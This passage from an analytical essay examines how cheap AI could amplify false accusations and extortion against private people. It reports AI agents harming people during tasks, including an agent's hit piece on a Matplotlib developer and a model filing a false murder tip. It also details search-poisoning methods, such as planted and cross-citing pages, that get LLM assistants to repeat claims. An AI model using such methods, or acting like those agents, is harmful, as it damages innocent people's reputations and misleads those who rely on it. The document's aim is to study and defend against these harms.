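The operation also posted comments in bulk. According to NPR, OpenAI compared the campaigns it had investigated and found that those aimed at established media appeared to reach more people than those built on fake social media accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have found much harder a few years ago. If Linvill is right, the falling cost of writing indirectly raised R as well as N, and the attention objection doesn't account for that effect.

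Not all of the almost 100 articles went through an editor. One of the false authors wrote in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, where anyone can post without review. A post there has a familiar web address, but that doesn't guarantee it readers.

The Russian operation spread further with less AI. Its operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI said this was apparently the widest-reaching operation it had found, because a political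 figure had responded publicly. Only a minority of the operation's work consisted of AI-generated fakes. The same operatives also ran a fake research center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was original work by local staff who didn't know whom they were working for.

The Bandera story spread because each person who passed it on already had an audience and a reason to care. Using famous people's names without reaching their audiences is easier and probably achieves less. In August 2026 OpenAI described accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The names might impress a visitor, but the operators still had to write social media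 posts to attract visitors.

It is harder for an attacker to borrow a publication's audience when the target is obscure. An editor may take an unknown writer's essay on the war with Iran because readers want essays about the war. A story about an accountant's quarrel with a client has to interest an editor at a local paper, and a competent reporter would call the accountant before publishing it.

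### Why the average misleads

Most of the evidence so far describes typical posts, which few people see. But when a few posts get nearly all the views, the typical post is a poor guide to the total. Suppose that out of 10,000 attacks, 9,999 get 20 views each and one gets a million. The average is 120 views, and the single hit accounts for 83% of all views. A researcher who examined 100 of the attacks at random would have a 99% chance of missing the hit and concluding that attacks get 20 views.

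If each attack has a small chance q of breaking out like this, independently of the others, then N attacks produce qN hits on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With q at one in 10,000:

| Attacks | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Someone who posts 100,000 attacks can therefore still do a lot of damage even if almost all of them fail. This is the best reply to the attention objection, and it is consistent with all of Graphika's findings. It also explains why an operation might reasonably keep producing material that nobody reads.

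The reply depends on q staying constant. If attackers make ten times as many attempts and each is a tenth as likely to break out, the number of hits doesn't change. There are good reasons to expect q to fall. The hits described above depended on a story that many people wanted, or on someone with an audience who passed it on, and generating more text doesn't provide either. The extra attacks are also likely to have more obscure targets. But q would have to fall as fast as N rises to cancel the effect completely, and nobody has measured q for attacks on private people.

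The number of attacks that reach a huge audience can also rise without much change in the danger to any one person. If 10,000 people each suffer one attack with these odds, on average one attack will reach a million viewers, but the accountant's chance is still one in 10,000. Even an enemy who posted 100 different versions would have only about a 1% chance of making the accountant notorious.

The Matplotlib article was one of the few attacks to reach a large audience, largely because the target replied and because an AI agent attacking someone was new. Later attacks of the same kind will be less novel, and most will be seen only by people who were already searching for the target's name.

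## Counting attacks that need only a few readers

The main reply to the attention objection is that a private person's reputation depends on a few dozen decision-makers, such as employers and prospective clients, so an attack that reaches them doesn't need a wider audience.

Suppose 20 prospective clients, each worth $2,000 a year, look up the accountant this year. If 30% of them read the accusation, it reaches only six people. If a quarter of those six hire someone else, the accountant loses 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 clients, or $3,000 a year.

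The attention limit hardly affects readers of this kind. Those 20 people will look up the accountant however many other people attackers write about that year, and pages about people with other names don't compete for the same search. If attackers target ten times as many people, they should therefore reach about ten times as many of these readers, as long as people look up the new targets as often as the old ones. Repeated attacks on one person add less, because someone who has already found one accusation learns little from finding more.

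### Searching for an uncommon name

A page attacking the accountant competes only with other pages that mention the same name, so an uncommon name makes an attack easier to find. Someone who shares a name with thousands of people is harder to attack this way, because an employer has to add a town or profession to the search and may still read about the wrong person.

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) retells a case that Daniel Solove described in 2007. A man in his mid-thirties had spent a short time in prison as a juvenile and had written about it in specialized journals. He had stayed out of trouble since, but anyone who googled his name could find the articles, and he lost jobs and relationships over them. The articles presumably had few readers, and no attacker or AI system was involved. Because the articles were true and he had written them himself, the case is evidence of the harm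 a name search can do, but not of how readers treat a stranger's accusation.

The damage also depends on how many decision-makers search online. A firm that hires through friends, or just phones the previous employer, won't see the page.

### Getting a page into an AI assistant's answer

A list of search results at least shows which website each claim comes from. An AI assistant that searches the web combines several pages into one answer, so a reader may not notice that a damaging claim comes from a single unknown site.

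In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily one new page gets into such answers. They made up 56 harmless claims on which the web had little or no information, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. For each claim they published a single page, written with ChatGPT. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, and collected 504 answers. They counted an attempt as a success if the answer used the page's content or linked to the page.

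The attempts succeeded 31% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on where the page was.

| Location of the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The writing mattered much less than the site. Pages with features that earlier research had linked to more citations by AI systems did no better than pages without them. The test was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect. An attacker using this route therefore gains little from cheaper or better text and a lot from a place on an established site, which is also what customers of pay-to-publish newspapers buy.

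Only 27% of the assistants' answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning or expressed doubt. The share was 41% when the question was skeptical and 16% when it was neutral, and an employer who types in an applicant's name will probably ask a neutral question. Excluding the new sites that nobody submitted, 109 of 369 answers (30%) passed on the planted material without a warning.

That average may not describe any particular target. Guerra and colleagues found that more than a third of the variation they couldn't otherwise explain came from differences between the topics. Some pages kept succeeding and others kept failing, for reasons the study didn't identify. If attacks on people behave the same way, the accusation will tend to reach either most of the accountant's 20 prospective clients or hardly any of them.

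The bigger uncertainty is whether results about red aircraft apply to people. The researchers' questions contained the invented term or claim, whereas an employer who asks about the accountant won't mention a stolen refund. Adding more of the page's vocabulary to a neutral question raised the success rate from 31% to 39%, so the attack might succeed less often when the question contains only a name. However, the researchers assumed that someone had already prompted the user to ask about an obscure subject. An attacker who writes about a person can skip that step, because the employer already has the name and a reason to look it up.

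### When the assistant has other sources

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test than citation, since an assistant can cite a page without endorsing it. An attack succeeded only if the answer recommended what the attacker was promoting. The study asked 13 models 44 questions about products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some real search results with fake ones. The attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, with rates of 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

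These differences between models are much larger than the ones Guerra and colleagues found, but the tests measured different things, and Guerra and colleagues didn't include Claude. They also chose subjects on which an assistant had almost nothing else to read, while most of the search results in the product test were still genuine. The accountant, who has a staff page and not much else online, is closer to the subjects Guerra and colleagues chose.

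Attacks were clearly more successful with several different sources. One fake page that appeared to come from an institution succeeded 14% of the time. Three fake pages succeeded 25% of the time when they seemed to agree independently, and 37% when they cited one another. Repeating the same source added nothing. So cheap text can help an attacker after all, by supplying a fake news item and forum thread to support the original accusation. But Chen, Ren and colleagues inserted their fake pages directly into the search results. A real attacker would first have to get a search engine to list each page, which makes three pages about three times as hard to deliver as one.

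An attacker may also not need the assistant to endorse the claim. An employer with 50 applicants can drop one over an accusation that the assistant calls unconfirmed, whereas a shopper won't buy a product that the assistant merely mentions. Among the failed attempts that used three cross-citing pages, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

### Answers about real people

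*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI alleges a man from Oregon and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. The man had posed on social media as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a "bonafide 49ers player" because they had picked up his false posts. He also appears to have shared a screenshot of one such answer from AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries.

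These women were checking a stranger before trusting him with money, and for some of them the check made things worse. However, the fraudster was inflating his own reputation and had accounts in his own name to do it with. An attacker writing about the accountant would have to compete with whatever the accountant has posted. It is also unclear from "occasionally" how many of the women got a correct answer.

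False answers can last a long time even when nobody has planted them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes the complaint of James Keene, a former FBI operative. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't mention a life sentence. He alleges that false statements were still appearing 16 months later, in late September 2026, long after he had complained. A judge has let part of the case proceed, but no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

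Google has since clarified that its definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the clarification to May 15, 2026, and notes that it only applies existing rules. Any improvement will therefore have to come from enforcement. The models and news events in Guerra and colleagues' test suggest that they ran it in early 2026, so their results probably can't show whether the clarification helped.

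Another partial fix is to tell models to question their sources and cross-check claims. When Chen, Ren and colleagues tried this with some models, the attacks' success rate fell, but not to zero. Too much suspicion also causes errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no fake page fooled, advised against the genuine OpenClaw software in eight of ten cases with no attack. An assistant that treats a thin record as a bad sign could hurt honest people who have never had much written about them.

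### Chatbot gossip

Krueger and Osler argue that some false statements chatbots make about people count as gossip. They define gossip as something a speaker tells a hearer about an absent person. It also has to be "juicy", which means it goes beyond common knowledge and suggests that the person has broken some norm. They say chatbot output has the same structure as human gossip and can do the same damage, especially since companies design chatbots to feel like friends. They don't think chatbots are conscious or have motives.

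The main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In 2023 he published a conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, friends and readers sent Roose hostile answers that other companies' chatbots had given about him. Google's Gemini criticized his "focus on sensationalism", and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers think this probably happened because later models were trained on articles about Sydney.

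Krueger and Osler call this bot-to-bot gossip "feral". People who gossip have to stay plausible to keep their listeners' trust, but nothing similar stops a claim from growing more exaggerated as it passes between AI systems. They also describe a more ordinary danger, in which an employer asks a chatbot about an applicant, gets a nasty answer and drops the applicant without saying why. They predict in the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* that people will start seeding chatbots with rumors on purpose.

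The philosophers' account of the employer is convincing, but there is less support for their claim that rumors turn feral. Roose's case shows several models giving hostile answers about one man, but not a particular accusation growing as it passes from one model to the next. Their other examples, such as ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, look like plain invention. Models may also filter out some implausible claims. In Guerra and colleagues' test, planted pages did worst when the question assumed a far-fetched conspiracy, although the researchers could only guess at the reason. A rumor that spreads through training data can't affect answers until the next model comes out, while a page that an assistant finds by searching can affect its answer within weeks.

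### Messages to an employer or family

An attacker can also write directly to the person whose opinion matters, such as the accountant's manager. The former partner already knows whom to write to, so cheap research makes little difference to them, but a stranger can now find out for a few dollars where the target works and who their relatives are.

Such messages may be less effective than they look, because the recipient usually knows the target. A manager who gets an anonymous email about an employee of ten years has plenty of other evidence and will probably ask the employee, who can then deny the accusation. By contrast, a recruiter who finds an accusation in a search can just call the next applicant. The target then gets no chance to respond and may never learn of the accusation.

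### Complaints to institutions

A complaint to the accountant's licensing body can do more damage than an email, since the body may be able to suspend a license. But the body has procedures that a recruiter lacks. Staff can dismiss a complaint that includes no evidence, and would normally ask the accountant to explain before punishing them. Even if the complaint fails, the accountant may spend days responding to it and worrying about it.

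An AI agent recently tested one institution's filter by accident. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They later found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

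The filter worked, but this was one tip from an agent that had no reason to disguise it. A detailed accusation against a named person, written as if by a witness, might have got through. The tip also sat in the spam folder for 81 days before anyone noticed it, and a real witness's tip could have been lost the same way if the filter had mistaken it for spam.

Balancing these two errors gets harder as false complaints multiply. Suppose an office receives 50 genuine complaints a day and its staff can read 60. Agents then add 540 false ones. Without a filter, the staff can read only about a tenth of what arrives. Suppose a good filter removes 95% of the false complaints and wrongly removes 5% of the genuine ones. That leaves 27 false and 47.5 genuine complaints, still more than the staff can read. If they pick 60 at random, they read about 38 of the original 50 genuine complaints and 22 of the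 540 false ones.

So the attention limit does apply here, because everyone who complains to the same office competes for the same staff. A flood gives the accountant some protection by making it less likely that anyone will read a particular false complaint about them. But it also hurts people with real grievances, a quarter of whom go unheard in this example. An office could instead require proof of identity or a fee. That would deter some attackers, but it would also deter clients who are afraid of the person they are reporting.

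### Threats that nobody else reads

Extortion can succeed even if the victim is the only reader. An attacker threatens to publish something unless the target pays, and a target who pays loses money even though the attack is never published. The formula for harm gives zero in this case because R is zero, so extortion needs a separate term, N · y · D, where N is now the number of threats, y is the share of victims who pay and D is the amount each pays. Victims who refuse may still be distressed, and attackers will carry out the threat against some of them.

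Lower costs should affect this kind of attacker more than any other. A threat is worth making when y · D is greater than its cost. Suppose one person in 200 would pay $300, so each threat brings in $1.50 on average. A human investigator who spends 18 minutes on each target at $25 an hour costs $7.50 per target, so the attacker loses money. If an agent does the research for 35 cents, the attacker makes an average of $1.15 per threat and has reason to send thousands. At $3 per target, the attacker would still lose money, so modest differences in price can determine whether this business is viable. The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting the money without getting caught, which AI doesn't obviously reduce.

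Unlike blackmail, a threat to post fake reviews works without a real secret. If the accountant has ten online reviews averaging 4.8 stars, five new one-star reviews bring the average down to 3.5. The same five reviews would barely change the average of a business with 1,000 reviews. Verifying five accounts by phone costs about $1.30 at the average American price, and a model can give each invented client a different complaint and style. The review site may still catch the fake reviews, but the accountant can't count on that when deciding whether to pay.

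Victims of pay-to-publish sites have paid many times what an article cost to publish to have it taken down. If articles are cheap to produce, people whom nobody previously bothered to threaten could face similar demands for smaller sums.

Falling costs could also make the threats less convincing. An extortionist who can publish for a few cents is more likely to carry out a threat, but someone who has received 30 threats and seen nothing happen will start deleting them like other spam. Paying also buys less protection when attacks are cheap, because a victim who pays one extortionist $300 can get the same threat from another the next day.

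## Judging whether readers believe the accusation

The next term in the formula for harm is b, the share of readers who believe the accusation. AI could raise b by tailoring the accusation to each reader or by building it from facts about the accountant. Researchers have tested the first approach many times, almost always with political arguments, but have tested the second much less. It seems that no one has published an experiment measuring whether people believe an AI-written accusation against a private individual, so any estimate of b has to come from research on related questions.

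### Adapting a message to its reader

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's demographic and political details. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them made no significant difference. Margetts told the University of Oxford (2024) that the study showed how persuasive GPT's "best message" was without targeting.

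A smaller experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. When GPT-4 also lacked it, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

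The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with a person, so it includes GPT-4's general skill at arguing. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information isolates the effect of personalization, a gain of 48.7% (1.812/1.219 ≈ 1.487). Salvi and colleagues first reported this gain as statistically significant, but a September 2026 *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error and raised the P value from 0.04 to 0.07. The gain could plausibly lie anywhere from −2.9% to +127.6%, and they no longer claim that the comparison proves a benefit. In October, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still wrongly cited 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

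The most precise estimate of the effect of personalization comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, in conversations covering 707 political issues, and tested three ways of personalizing the conversation. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, about a twentieth of the 9.4 points that the average conversation moved them. No method added more than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be persuasive.

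Other results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found a significant advantage for personalized ChatGPT messages across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

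Part of the disagreement comes from sample size, since a study with a few hundred people per condition can easily miss a small effect or exaggerate it. Studies also differ in whether they measure how persuasive readers find a message or whether readers' opinions change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological profiles, which may work better than matching them to age and party. The largest experiments deserve the most weight, and they suggest that personalization has a real but small effect.

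Even that small gain is hard for an attacker to get. A web page about the accountant shows every reader the same text, so the attacker would have to guess who will read it, and tailoring it to the wrong audience may be worse than not tailoring it at all. Tailoring is practical mainly in a private message to someone the attacker knows about, such as the accountant's manager.

### From paid participants to ordinary readers

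Leaving personalization aside, AI is now very good at changing minds in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. The AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached.

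An attack posted on a blog is a static message rather than a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so a static page loses about a third of a conversation's persuasive effect. Their participants had also agreed to discuss the issue, unlike someone who happens to come across a blog post.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times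 as much.

Velez and colleagues emphasize that natural openings were rare, and 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, those people moved by only 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark apparently also persuades much less than a focused argument. Someone who looks up the accountant is probably more attentive than these chatbot users were, and has already raised the subject.

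### Opinions about people

All of these political experiments measured opinions on issues. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compiled topics from a polling company's website, they removed those that referred directly to individual people. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on named people. Its chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and changed voters' preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. As Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They also already knew a lot about the candidates, whereas a recruiter may know nothing about the accountant except the accusation.

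In Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, 30 participants saw unfamiliar faces next to headlines about what each person had done. Some headlines appeared on the websites of news outlets that Germans generally trust, and others on the websites of outlets they distrust. Participants later judged people with negative headlines more harshly. The effect was almost the same for both kinds of outlet, even though participants rated the outlets' credibility very differently.

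If that result holds generally, a smear on a disreputable website hurts nearly as much as one in a respected newspaper. But the study was small, and participants were told to judge each person from the information they had seen, which pushed them toward this result. The distrusted outlets were also famous, and readers may be more skeptical of an anonymous blog.

### What true details add

An attacker who has spent $3 on research can surround a false accusation with true details. Experiments on political persuasion give an indirect reason to expect this to work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Inaccurate claims had no extra effect beyond adding to the number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News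 in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A false accusation with six accurate details may therefore be more persuasive than one without them, though details about someone's career may not work the same way as statistics about immigration.

True details can also work as innuendo. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used the innocent fact that "John and his wife met with a marriage therapist" to fit a story about John having an affair. In a pilot test, 100 people rated how likely this fact alone was to imply the affair, and the average was 3.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint. Once people had also read about the affair, they rated the affair 4.94 as an explanation for the therapist visit. An attacker with a file on the accountant can look for similar facts, such as a recent house purchase to go with the story about the stolen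 refund.

The main experiments can't show how much the detail about the therapist added, because Mickelberg and colleagues included it in every condition. Measuring its effect would require showing the same accusation to some readers with the detail and to others without it.

Research on gossip suggests why an anonymous attack might be less convincing than a rumor from a friend. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, people recorded 5,284 instances of gossip. About three quarters came from first-hand experience, and 68% was face to face, so the listener could usually ask questions. According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, people believe gossip more readily when several independent sources repeat it, and they also consider the speaker's relationship to the target. *Don't Shoot the Messenger?* cites evidence that negative gossip hurts the speaker's own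 reputation most when the motive looks selfish.

These habits would protect the accountant from a former partner who spoke openly, because readers would know about the grudge. With AI, the partner can pose as three unrelated former clients, which hides the motive and imitates independent sources. Whether readers would fall for this is uncertain. The reactions to the Matplotlib article show only that some people will side with an attacker they know to be a machine.

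### What remains after a correction

People often keep relying on an explanation of an event, such as the cause of a fire, after learning that it was false. Corrections seem to work better for accusations against people. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about John. One statement accused him of something bad, such as having an affair or kicking his dog in the head, and for some participants a later statement retracted the accusation. In one experiment the accusation still hurt John's image after the retraction, but in the other two the retraction removed its effect entirely.

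The earlier studies they review were also split. Readers no longer thought worse of a fictional student once they learned that he hadn't slapped his girlfriend. But in an experiment by Thorson, a political candidate falsely accused of taking money from a convicted felon still suffered after a correction, though only among supporters of the other party. A retracted psychiatric diagnosis also kept hurting people's opinions of a patient. This may be because an accusation survives when it fits what readers already believe about people of that kind. Somebody who thinks accountants are crooks, for example, may still distrust an accountant who has been cleared.

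A warning label is less reliable than a retraction. In *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, people normally trusted a face less after seeing it with a negative headline than with a positive one. Marking the headlines as "disputed" removed this difference in one experiment but not in another.

These retractions were unusually favorable to the target. Participants saw "John did NOT have an affair with his best friend's wife" only a few statements after the accusation, from the same source and with "NOT" in capital letters. A recruiter who has already moved on to the next applicant won't see a retraction like this.

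### How far readers should discount accusations

If false accusations become common, sensible readers should trust accusations less. Suppose that 80 of every 100 accusations people come across are true, and that readers can't tell which. They should then give each one an 80% chance of being true. In general, with T true accusations and F false ones, Bayes' rule gives

c = T / (T + F)

where c is the reader's credence, meaning how probable the reader considers the accusation. If cheap AI raises the false ones from 20 to 200 and the true ones stay at 80, credence falls to 80/280, or about 29%. Multiplying the credence by the number of accusations shows where the belief goes.

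| False accusations | Credence in each accusation | Total belief in false ones | Total belief in true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 64 |
| 200 | 29% | 57 | 23 |
| 2,000 | 4% | 77 | 3 |

The first tenfold increase in false accusations raises total belief in them only about 3.6 times. The total can never exceed 80, the number of true accusations, no matter how many more attackers publish, and this limits the scaling argument. But the last two columns always add up to 80, so true accusations lose whatever belief false ones gain. As false accusations multiply, each one does less harm to an innocent person, but guilty people get away with more.

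The example assumes that readers know the proportions of true and false accusations, which nobody does. It also assumes that the number of true accusations stays fixed, but AI helps cheated clients write clear complaints too. If true accusations doubled to 160 while false ones rose to 200, credence would fall only to 44%.

Readers can also consider whether an accusation contains accurate personal details. Suppose 90% of true accusations contain them but only 10% of false ones do, because research takes effort. Details then multiply the odds that an accusation is true by nine. Even with 200 false accusations to 80 true ones, the odds for a detailed accusation are (80/200) × 9 = 3.6, a credence of 78%. Once AI makes this research easy and 90% of false accusations contain details as well, details no longer help readers distinguish true from false, and credence drops back to 29%. The first attackers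 to use AI research therefore gain the most. Later attackers gain less because readers no longer treat details as evidence, which also hurts honest accusers who took the trouble to get the details right.

Readers would give true accusations more credence if they considered the source. Suppose newspapers that check their facts publish 60 of the 80 true accusations and only 5 of the 200 false ones. Readers who know this can conclude that a newspaper's accusation has a 92% chance of being true and an anonymous one 9%. Across the 80 true accusations, these probabilities add up to 57, compared with 23 if readers ignore the source. But almost all of the 57 comes from accusations that newspapers published, so a client with a genuine complaint about an accountant too obscure for newspapers to cover would still struggle to be believed.

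### How real readers depart from the rule

Baum and Abdel Rahman's participants didn't take the source into account when they judged people, though nobody had asked them to. Readers may also be slow to notice that a larger share of accusations is false. If they still gave every accusation an 80% chance of being true after the number of false ones had risen to 200, total belief in false accusations would be 160, nearly three times what the rule allows. The DCWeekly survey is slight evidence of this problem, since the site didn't lose credibility when it switched to AI. Attacks could therefore do the most damage in the years before people adjust.

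Discounting helps even less when decision-makers can act on a weak suspicion. Suppose an employer would lose $50,000 by hiring a thief, while moving on to the next applicant costs $1,000. The employer should reject anyone whose chance of being a thief is above 2%. If credence in an accusation falls from 80% to 29%, the employer still rejects the applicant, and false accusations would have to reach 3,920 before the employer ignored them. Until then, ten times as many false accusations would lead to ten times as many innocent applicants being rejected. A friend who would break off contact only if the accusation was more likely true than not would stop acting on such accusations once credence fell to 29%. The same increase in attacks could therefore leave the accountant's friendships intact and still make it hard to find work.

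### The liar's dividend

A guilty person can exploit readers' doubts by calling a true report fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal about one of four politicians saying something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation, either by saying that nobody can know what is true anymore or by blaming political opponents.

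When the scandal was reported in writing, both statements raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In one experiment, 44% of people who read only about the scandal said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed to the politician.

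Video was much harder to deny. In three of four tests, calling a real video a deepfake brought no significant gain. The exception was a statement blaming opponents, tested just after the 2022 elections.

It is less clear that the dividend comes from doubt about the report. Most of the experiments found no significant drop in belief in the scandal. Only the last one, which used a more direct question about whether the politician had said the words, found a drop, from 44% to about 35%. The dividend may not depend on claims of misinformation either. Claiming that a story was fake earned more support than apologizing, but not significantly more than an ordinary denial, a tactic that long predates concerns about AI.

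The same effect might help an innocent accountant. If readers believe guilty politicians who call a story fake, they may also believe an accountant who says so truthfully, which would lower b for false attacks. But politicians have supporters and a public platform, and Schiff and colleagues didn't test denials by strangers.

Shambaugh forecast a threat to the social order. The dividend makes a future in which anyone can ruin anyone less likely, because readers who dismiss accusations also dismiss false ones. But it makes another version of the threat more likely, in which people lose a way of holding each other to account. Employees who report a boss, or clients who warn others about a dishonest accountant, need readers to take an accusation seriously before a court has confirmed it. In November 2026 GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* warned of a similar problem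 in journalism, where fabricated articles could lead the public to ignore real revelations and trust the press less.

The evidence for such a loss of accountability is still modest. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a report fake didn't reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing, though a single statement may not be enough to change a general attitude. All five experiments took place between February 2021 and November 2022, before convincing fake video became cheap to make. Guilty politicians had the most trouble denying accusations backed by video, but their denials may work better now that viewers have a better reason to doubt it.

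## Estimating the cost and speed of defense

Readers who doubt the accusation help the accountant for free, but only once they are reading it. Model developers and platforms can act before then, and the accountant, the courts and volunteers who write corrections can act afterward. Whether any of them can keep up depends mostly on how much time and money they must spend on each additional attack.

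According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, Shambaugh invoked Brandolini's law, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini's 2013 aphorism that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The figure is rhetorical, and nobody seems to have measured the ratio for attacks on private people. It could easily be higher. If the accountant spends an eight-hour day, at $25 an hour, answering an attack that cost $3 to research and write, the defense costs about 67 times as much as the attack.

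But the law describes one person answering one claim. Many defenses have a fixed cost F, such as the cost of building a filter, and a smaller cost m for each attack they handle. With N attacks, the average cost per attack is

F/N + m

A filter that costs $50,000 to build and 0.1 cents per attack to run costs an average of $500 per attack if it handles 100 attacks, and 5.1 cents if it handles a million. Its average cost falls below the cost of a $3 attack after about 17,000 attacks. The accountant's reply has almost no fixed cost to spread, so it costs $200 however many other people are under attack.

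| Defense | Who pays | Cost or time per case | What more attacks do to the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by model developers | Developer | About 0.1 cents per text screened | Very little |
| Removal by platforms | Platform, and whoever reports the attack | Up to 48 hours for intimate images in the US | Little for copies, a lot for new material |
| Community notes | Volunteers and platform | At least 17 minutes of volunteers' time per published note | Raise it in proportion |
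| The target's reply | Target | Hours to days | Raise it unless attacks repeat the same claim |
| Courts | Target, who may recover some of it | Over £100,000 and almost two years in the Mkrtchyan case | Raise it in proportion |

### Screening by model developers

A company that hosts a model can check every request and every answer. Checking an article as long as the Matplotlib agent's costs about 0.1 cents at the price Chen and colleagues assumed for text a model reads. That is an eighth of the cost of writing the article.

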